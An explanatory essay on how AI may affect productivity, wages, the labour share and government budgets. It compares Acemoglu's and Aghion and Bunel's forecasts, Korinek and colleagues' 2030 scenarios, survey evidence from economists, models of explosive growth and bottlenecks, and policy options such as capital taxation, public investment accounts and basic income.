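A lower labour share would reduce the government's payroll tax revenue. Nonfarm business produces about 76% of GDP, and the main payroll taxes take 15.3% of most wages. If the sector's labour share fell by one percentage point, the government would therefore lose at most about 0.12% of GDP a year in payroll tax (76% × 1% × 15.3%). Taxes on profits would offset some of that loss.

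Anthropic proposes that governments prepare stronger support for workers and expand it mainly according to the unemployment rate, while also watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income. In late 2026, unemployment is below the 5% that Anthropic uses for its mildest scenario, but the labour force is shrinking, wages are growing more slowly than prices, and the labour share is at a record low.

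## Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, and why they differ

AI's effects on jobs and wages are still small or uncertain, so people who expect large changes, or hardly any, rely mostly on forecasts. Two of the best-known forecasts differ tenfold. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) forecasts that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, while *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) forecasts 6.8%. The two papers use the same formula and differ only in the numbers they put into it.

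### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If an activity becomes slightly cheaper, the economy's TFP rises by the percentage saving multiplied by spending on that activity as a share of GDP.

Suppose a country spends 1% of its GDP on handling insurance claims, and AI makes this work 10% cheaper. People and equipment worth 0.1% of GDP are free to produce other things, so TFP rises by about 0.1%. This estimate doesn't depend on what those people do next, because in a competitive economy their work is worth about as much to another employer as it was to the insurers.

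The theorem is accurate only for small savings. If AI halves the cost of handling claims, TFP rises by about 0.5%. If the number of claims stays the same, claims handling then makes up only about 0.5% of GDP, so halving its cost again raises TFP by about 0.25%.

### From the theorem to a forecast

To apply the theorem to AI, a forecaster needs to know how much of the economy AI will affect and how much it will cut costs there. Acemoglu splits each into two parts.

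The affected part of the economy is the share of tasks exposed to AI, multiplied by the share of those tasks for which AI is worth its cost. The average saving is the percentage AI saves on labour, multiplied by labour's share of the total cost, because AI saves a claims handler's time but not the rent on the office. Together these give

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × saving on labour × labour share

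With Acemoglu's numbers, the gain over ten years is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

With Aghion and Bunel's, it is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8%

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool from MIT Stone Center, shows the two forecasts side by side and lets readers try their own numbers.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
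| Exposed share of the economy | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

The forecasts are far apart because several moderate differences in their inputs all go in the same direction and multiply. No single input explains the gap. If Acemoglu had used 60% for exposure and kept his other numbers, his forecast would have been 2.0%.

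### Where the numbers come from

Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks by whether a language model could greatly reduce the time they take. Gmyrek and colleagues also studied tasks and found a similar share for rich countries, 18.5%. Aghion and Bunel instead chose an estimate by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require, which is probably too loose a standard. A claims handler's job requires reading comprehension, which AI has, but this doesn't tell us how many of the handler's tasks AI could do. The 20% figure had better support when Acemoglu chose it, although the ratings date from 2023, before AI agents could work alone for hours.

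The evidence is weakest for the profitable share. Both forecasts rely on a study of computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at the costs of the time, American firms would find computer vision worthwhile in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied this figure to AI in general and held it constant for ten years. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes AI will not get cheaper. They assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which in Svanberg's projections raises the profitable share to about 50% within ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would reach about 80%.

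The 23% figure is now dated. The price of a language model of a given ability has recently fallen by about 70% a year, faster than in any of those projections. But an insurer also has to connect the model to its records, test it and train staff, and those costs fall more slowly.

Acemoglu estimated the saving on labour by averaging two experiments, in customer support (14%) and professional writing (40%). Aghion and Bunel used the customer-support tool's later gain of about 25% and added a trial in which programmers finished 55.8% faster. Acemoglu had left that trial out because its task was too narrow. The averages mix increases in output per hour with reductions in time, but converting them all to reductions in time would change the results by less than two percentage points. A larger problem is that the experiments used models from 2020 to 2023. Newer models probably save more on the same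 tasks, but ordinary work includes many tasks that suit AI less well than the ones researchers chose.

Acemoglu also thinks that 0.66% is too high. The early experiments involved tasks with a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings on tasks such as deciding on a fair settlement for an injured driver, where the right decision depends on context and AI has no record of correct decisions to learn from. Allowing for this lowered the forecast in his 2024 draft from 0.71% to less than 0.55%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

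US figures since 2024 suggest that Acemoglu's forecast is too low. They are consistent with AI having added 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Even at 0.1 points, AI would have added about 0.25% in two and a half years, more than a third of what Acemoglu expects in ten years. The comparison is loose, because labour productivity also rises when firms add equipment. Combining Acemoglu's exposure figure with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs gives 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 points a year. If AI only makes existing work cheaper, this estimate is easier to defend than either published forecast.

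### Other forecasts of the same kind

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also follows Acemoglu's method, but counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It assumes that AI affects about 10% of GDP at first and cuts labour costs there by 25%, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026). It projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

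*AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Economic Index applied the same approach to records of conversations with Claude and arrived at a much higher forecast, 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. But people mostly bring Claude the tasks it does well, so the savings in those conversations are a poor guide to the savings across all work.

Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast without the formula, by comparing AI with electricity and computers. Labour productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 percentage points a year higher after electricity spread through industry than before the First World War, and growth in the United States rose by 0.8 points during the computer boom. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. They attribute the whole of each acceleration to the technology, although electric motors may explain only about half of the American surge in the 1920s.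 Aghion and Bunel expect the faster growth to end once firms have adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up research.

### Why the formula misses restructuring

An economist who applied the same formula to electric motors in 1890 would have forecast a gain of at most about 3% for a factory, because power was a small part of its costs. Manufacturers later often reported gains of 20% to 30%.

The forecast would have failed because it included only the savings factories would make by doing the same work in the same way. To get the right answer, the economist would have had to guess that owners would rearrange their machines, and so enter a large saving on all of a factory's costs. Restructuring can affect the result only through the numbers a forecaster chooses.

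The formula also gives no weight to work that nobody pays for yet or to products that do not exist yet. Before AI agents, companies spent almost nothing on rewrites like Bun's, so even a very large percentage saving on them adds almost nothing to the forecast.

Assuming a fixed saving also leaves out later improvement. In a preliminary study of important American industries, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that, within tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. They conclude that the main benefit of automation is that machines keep getting better. If AI takes over a task at 10% less than a person's cost, and its cost then falls by about 3% a year relative to the person's, the saving after ten years is about a third.

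### Three scenarios for 2030

The formula gives the same result whether AI does a task alone or helps a person do it, because it counts only the saving, so it can't show how workers and owners of capital divide the gain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger model around this formula that includes wages, investment and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute published the model in September.

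The model divides American workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and AI affects only their tasks. The others include builders, drivers and cleaners. If AI takes over some of the tasks of claims handlers, for example, this is what happens in the model:

1. The tasks become cheaper, which raises TFP as in Hulten's theorem.
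2. Money that paid claims handlers for those tasks goes to the owners of computers and other capital, so the labour share falls. New tasks for people can offset part of the fall.
3. Firms need more capital. Its return rises, which attracts more investment.
4. The economy produces more and needs more of the work AI cannot do, such as car repairs, so employment and pay rise in those occupations.
5. Displaced claims handlers look for work, often in a new field. Unemployment rises because this takes time and because wages in cognitive occupations fall too slowly to keep everyone employed.

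Korinek and colleagues chose three sets of inputs for 2030 and do not say how likely any of them is.

| Inputs for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (the product of the two) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
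| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the substantial scenario, Hulten's theorem gives a TFP gain of

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%

Here 0.6 is the labour share, and 0.45 is the 57% productivity gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits large changes better than percentages. The full model gives these results:

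| Results for 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
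| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by much more than TFP because the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. With capital's share of income at 40%, this capital deepening adds roughly 5.5 percentage points to GDP, which is most of the extra output.

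In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger. Nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI.

### How far to trust the scenarios

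The results for wages depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured for AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the cost of renting capital increases its supply by 3%. They acknowledge that ordinary saving over five years would add less, but argue that investors around the world finance AI computers and that companies can build them in a year or two. If the supply rose by only 1%, average pay in the substantial scenario would be 1.6% lower than without AI, instead of 2.1% higher.

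Whether AI would mainly lower pay or cause unemployment is similarly uncertain, and depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, pay in cognitive occupations would be 42% lower than without AI, but 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would be slightly higher than without AI, and unemployment among cognitive workers would reach 24%.

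All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026. Users' conversations with Claude suggest that AI can affect 14% of work, and Korinek and colleagues assume that people use it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030, that share grows about threefold in the modest scenario, ninefold in the substantial one and twentyfold in the extreme one. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so current data cannot rule out any of them.

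The model omits advanced robots, recessions, financial crises, catastrophes and government responses. It also omits improvements in machines already in use before AI and the extra demand from building data centres. It assumes that everyone in an occupational group earns the same and that a claims handler who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, so it understates what displaced workers lose.

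AI speeds up research very little in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Faster research also doesn't improve AI in the model. Any improvement AI makes to AI has to be included in the chosen inputs, so the model cannot produce growth that keeps accelerating.

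Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, reports further objections from economists who reviewed the model. Some questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario understates effects that are already visible.

The substantial scenario's position in the middle of the table does not make it the most likely, but Korinek and colleagues found that ordinary Americans' expectations come close to it. They surveyed 10,980 adults about AI's abilities and use in 2030 and entered the answers into the model. In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI. Individual views varied widely, and about 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it.

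### What economists expect

Economists who make their own forecasts mostly expect much less change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and research organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026.

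Participants considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person a day, and can unload some dishwashers. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all freelance software jobs that would take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate scenario 47.4%, and the rapid scenario 14.0%.

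They also made forecasts for the US economy, first overall and then assuming rapid progress.

| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year, five years to 2030 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour share, 2030 | 54.3% | 52.0% |
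| Labour share, 2050 | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expects economic growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, even if AI can do most tasks better than people by 2030. AI experts expect 5.3% in the same scenario. Economists pointed out that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars could hold growth back. Participants with the highest growth forecasts more often expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs.

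The survey and Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario differ mainly in what AI use achieves. If progress is rapid, the surveyed economists expect generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030. In the extreme scenario, people and firms use AI for 30% of work, which is not much more, but GDP grows by 15.4%. Some of the difference arises because AI does most of that 30% alone, while assisted hours still require a person.

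### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published forecasts. Cunningham, an economist, has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found the opposite when they divided the variance (a measure of spread) in economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 into four parts.

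| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% |

Economists disagree about how fast AI will improve and about what it would do to growth, and the second disagreement accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread in their forecasts as the first. Most of the spread, however, comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts.

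The economists do disagree about the pace of AI progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability below 17%, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. This barely affects their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add so little. If one economist gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it a 30% chance, and both believe it would raise growth by 1 percentage point, their growth forecasts differ by only 0.25 points. If both believed it would raise growth by 12 points, roughly as in the extreme scenario, the gap would be 3 points.

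Cunningham and Karger may therefore both be right about the people they studied. When very capable AI arrives matters a great deal to forecasters who think it would transform the economy, but most economists in the survey do not think it would.

The survey has weaknesses that could make its forecasts too cautious. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and the website prominently displayed past economic data, which may have drawn answers towards historical averages. Participants could also picture different abilities when they read the same description of AI, and their disagreement about AI would then be counted as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because participants' written explanations described broadly similar systems.

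The description of slow progress already looks out of date for software, since the rewrite of Bun was far more than a day's work for one person. But the descriptions also covered robots, for which there is no comparable evidence. In a separate survey in February 2026, experts thought rapid progress was more likely, but their economic forecasts were about the same. This fits the finding that economists' views on growth depend little on how fast they think AI will improve.

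### Which signs the forecasts include

These forecasts cover only two of the five signs of restructuring in any detail. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 3.9% between mid-2026 and 2030, compared with 21.5% in the extreme scenario. The labour share falls by about 4 percentage points in the substantial scenario, nearly as much as in the four decades after 1980. The economists in the survey also expect it to fall, but more slowly.

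The forecasts cannot show which firms will lead or what firms will buy from other firms. The model represents competitive markets but not individual companies, so its results would be the same if new insurers replaced all the old ones.

Korinek and colleagues do not model public institutions either, but their figures can be used to roughly estimate payroll tax revenue. If the labour share fell by 15 percentage points, as in the extreme scenario, this revenue would fall by up to 2.3 percentage points as a share of GDP (15 × the 15.3% tax rate). In dollars, it would be about the same as without AI, because total wages would be about the same, but the government would have far more unemployed people to support.

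## What would follow if machines could do almost all work

Even in the extreme scenario for 2030, people and firms use AI for less than a third of all work. The case for a much larger change starts from the fact that earlier machines could do only some kinds of work. When tractors replaced farm workers, the workers found jobs in factories, shops and offices, because there was plenty of work that tractors could not do. If machines could do almost everything, displaced workers would have few such jobs to move to, but output would also stop depending on the number of available workers.

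### Why growth could speed up

Labour is probably the only important input that an economy can't easily expand as it grows, according to Epoch AI's 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI*. A company can buy more machines, but a second computer does little for a claims handler who already has one, so investment alone cannot keep an economy growing for long.

That limit disappears if machines can do all the work, including building machines. Suppose a fully automated economy has $100 of machines that produce $40 of output a year. People consume $25 and invest $15, of which $5 replaces machines that wear out. The stock of machines and output both grow by 10% a year, even if nobody invents anything.

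If machines also do research, the growth rate can rise. Suppose their research makes every machine 10% more productive, so the same $100 of machines produces $44 instead of $40. Investing the same share of output then adds $11.50 of machines after replacements, so growth rises to 11.5%. The economy can also afford more research.

New ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against this. Suppose AI's ability to do research doubles in two years, so that it then does twice as much research a year. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research, it arrives in 1.5 years, and the one after that in 1.125 years. The total time for all future doublings is

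2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 years

Economists call this a singularity, meaning that the model's output becomes infinite at a finite date. A real economy would hit some limit the model leaves out, but it could grow extremely fast before then. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, the second would take 3 years and the third 4.5, so progress would slow.

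*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several kinds of research. Progress in one kind helps the others, and higher output pays for more of all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. This suggests that explosive growth may need little automation outside software, but the result assumes that no part of software research still requires people.

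### The bottleneck reply

The main reply comes from economists who have long taken explosive growth seriously. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argued that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. One of them, Charles Jones, points out that an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

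A formula shows how bottlenecks limit the gain. Suppose that labour is the only scarce input, people can move freely between tasks, and machines make a share s of all work free. Output then grows by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − e))

where e measures how easily tasks can replace one another. If e is 0, they can't. Every insurance claim needs a certain amount of reading and a certain amount of repair, and no quantity of free reading will mend a car. As e approaches 1, free tasks become such good replacements for costly ones that output rises without limit.

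Two gains multiply together in this formula. People whose tasks become free move to the remaining work, which raises output by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The economy also substitutes free work for work that is still costly. When e is 0.5, the two gains are equal. If 30% of work becomes free, each gain is a factor of 1.43, and output roughly doubles (1.43 × 1.43 ≈ 2.04).

| Share of work that becomes free | Output if nobody moves, e = 0.5 | Output if people move, e = 0.5 | Output if people move, e = 0.3 |
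|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.03 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 720 times |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so even free and unlimited software would raise output by only a few per cent. Automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. With e at 0.5 and workers able to move to other tasks, making the first 5% of work free raises output by 11%, while going from 90% to 95% quadruples it.

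The gain in output depends heavily on whether people can move to other work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider what would happen if machines did all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP, for free. With an elasticity of substitution (e) of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth if nobody moved, and by almost 80% if everyone moved to the remaining work and nothing else was scarce. A real economy would be somewhere in between, since an accountant can become an electrician but needs years of training, and electricians need tools and buildings to wire.

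In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines across the economy improve at the pace they have in American business since 1950, even if machines eventually take over every task. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual long-run rate, so the American economy isn't on that path yet. In a later version, growth in the fastest case reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones assumes.

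The bottleneck reply is a good reason to doubt that partial automation will transform growth, even if AI becomes superb at software or at all office work. But it doesn't refute the argument about full automation, since the same formula predicts enormous gains when the last tasks are automated. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His main disagreement with people who expect a growth explosion is about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

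### Where the bottlenecks are in 2026

Research matters most for the explosive scenario, and people still do an essential part of it. A computer can do huge calculations almost instantly, but as Jones points out, people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

Saving time on the other steps therefore has a limited effect. Suppose AI saves a scientist seven hours of a 40-hour week. If the scientist spends all seven on the remaining work, output rises by about 21% (40 ÷ 33). It rises by less if the scientist has to wait for laboratory space or for cells to grow.

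By late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. New methods of training AI are harder to develop, because researchers have to pay for experiments to find out whether an idea works. Faster thinking therefore helps less here than in mathematics, unless AI also gets much better at choosing which experiments to run.

Physical work is probably the larger obstacle outside research. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, roughly as many as in each of the previous three years. Most robots work in factories designed around them. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but they too do one narrow kind of work. Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will keep some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly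 patient with dementia through a confused night. Better AI could shorten that time by making robots easier to train, but the 2024 figures are too old to show whether this has started.

### What would happen to wages

Korinek and colleagues explain that in ordinary economic models, workers eventually receive all the gains from better technology. Companies can always build more machines, so competition brings the return on machines back to its usual level, and the remaining gains go to labour, which is still scarce. This reasoning fails if machines can replace people in every task.

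Jones and Tonetti's simulations show how much depends on the last few tasks.

| What machines can eventually do | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| All but a fixed 3% of tasks | Falls towards zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |
| All but a share that keeps shrinking and never reaches zero | Stays at about 37% | Keeps rising slowly |
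| Every task | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

Workers end up with nearly all the income even when machines do 97% of tasks, because the machines' products become so cheap that people spend almost nothing on them. Nearly all spending goes to the few things that still need a person. Nurses and electricians would be very well paid in such an economy, and many other people would have to move into those jobs.

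*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by ranking tasks by complexity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.) If there is always enough work too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human ability has an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse while output keeps growing. Wages can also fall earlier if machines take over tasks faster than companies invest, because too many people then compete for the remaining work with too little equipment. A shortage of something nobody can make more of, such as land, makes the fall in wages worse.

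Wages could collapse without falling to zero. If machines can do a job, an employer won't pay a person more than the cost of the computing power needed to do it. Suppose AI needs 10 hours of computer time to do a claims handler's weekly work. If computer time rents for $5 an hour, the handler can earn at most $50 a week. If demand from other uses raises the rent to $50 an hour, the limit rises to $500. So people's pay would depend partly on how scarce computing power was.

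The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes two routes to full automation (Fortune, 2026). If computing power is the limit, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to change jobs. If AI's abilities are the limit, automation comes in jumps, and people whose tasks AI cannot do yet may get large but temporary pay rises while others lose theirs. Fortune considers the second route closer to the current situation.

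Single occupations may show the same pattern well before the whole economy does. Jones thinks that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its pay, because the worker becomes more productive at the remaining tasks, while automating every task lowers it. He gives Uber drivers as an example of full automation. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, argues that automation could be good for workers, but only if machines are vastly better than the people they replace. Workers would then benefit, as customers, from much lower prices.

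### Government budgets when income moves to capital

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how four scenarios would affect US federal debt. The Congressional Budget Office projects that, without any further effect from AI, debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% after 30 years. The table shows how each scenario would change that projection if Congress left policy unchanged.

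| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Fewer people in work | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | −39 |
| 2 | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | +16% | −49 |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | +16% | About −49 |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | −49 |

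Debt still rises in all four scenarios, and the improvement may not happen. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than GDP. For instance, public pensions rise with prices rather than wages once people retire, so pensioners fall behind workers when wages grow quickly. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would accept such changes, because for decades it has kept taxes and many kinds of spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

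The budget depends on who receives the income as well as on how fast the economy grows. The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second but reduces debt by the same amount, because all the extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes more lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of 15%, compared with an average of 25.9% on all income of the richest fifth. If that fifth received the extra income as wages too, debt would fall by 94 points, to about 81% of GDP, below today's level.

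None of these scenarios comes close to full automation. To see how full automation could affect public finances, suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital, and the government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%.

| | Today | Output doubles and wages disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Wages after tax | 42 | 0 |
| Capital income after tax | 34 | 170 |
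| Tax revenue | 24 | 30 |
| Tax revenue as a share of output | 24% | 15% |

Tax revenue rises from 24 to 30, but the 6 extra units cannot replace the 42 that workers used to take home. To replace all 42 and keep funding its existing services, the government would need 66, which would require a 33% tax on capital income. Owners would still have 134 after tax, nearly four times as much as before. The government could raise this money provided that the higher tax did not drive investment away and owners did not have the political power to block it.

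### Taxes, ownership and basic income

Governments could raise that money by increasing existing tax rates on profits and on gains from selling shares. The United States could also tax gains that currently escape tax when the owner dies. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital reduce saving and investment, and that owners can move capital to other countries. A US federal tax on wealth itself might be unconstitutional. Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to tax consumption more, which would reach existing fortunes, but only when their owners spend them. Others propose taxing computing power or the use of AI. These taxes would slow AI down, which some of their supporters want, but they would also tax the source of the growth.

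Public ownership is the main alternative to taxation. A government could buy shares through a national investment fund, or put shares into an account for every citizen. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate but would probably find it harder to take shares away from the public. Companies can also avoid taxes more easily than they can avoid paying their shareholders.

The practical problems are considerable. If the government borrows to buy shares and they lose value, it still owes the debt. Much of the wealth from AI arises in companies that have not yet listed their shares, so a fund that waits for a listing may miss most of the gain. Politicians might use the fund to reward favoured companies. Individual accounts avoid some of that danger, but people who can sell their shares may sell too early or invest badly.

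Anthropic proposes investment accounts for children and all working-age adults, funded partly with shares in AI companies. It wants the accounts to start before any disruption is visible because investments take time to grow, and it accepts that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon. Anthropic's own shares would be among those in the accounts, so the proposal might also increase public support for the company's success.

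A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help sooner. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for each American would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. That is about 16% of today's GDP, but it would be 8% of an economy twice as large. Cost is a strong objection now, but it would be much weaker in the world where people would most need the payments. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

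People may want more than money. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67% thought a world in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need work for purpose and dignity. 39% preferred guaranteed public jobs for such a world, and 31% preferred a universal payment. Karger and colleagues found that experts want narrower measures, such as retraining. Retraining makes sense if displaced workers have other jobs to go to, but it is of little use if machines can do those jobs too.

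Because nobody knows which scenario is coming, Dynan and colleagues suggest starting some policies on a small scale or passing laws that take effect automatically. For example, a law might require the government to start buying stocks if capital's share of income rose above a set level. Waiting for clear evidence is especially risky in their fourth scenario, because by then the owners of capital may be powerful enough to prevent any change.

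### Which signs would change

By definition, full automation would transform the work people do. It would probably also change what firms do themselves and what they buy. An insurer that now employs claims handlers would rent most of its labour from the owners of the computers, unless it bought its own computers. The models cannot predict which companies would lead.

Labour's share of income would collapse if machines could do everything, but it could rise if they could do everything except a few essential tasks. Revenue from taxes on wages would rise or fall with that share.

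Restructuring on this scale could happen without explosive growth. In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, total factor productivity grows only one percentage point a year faster than expected, yet after 30 years workers who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI.
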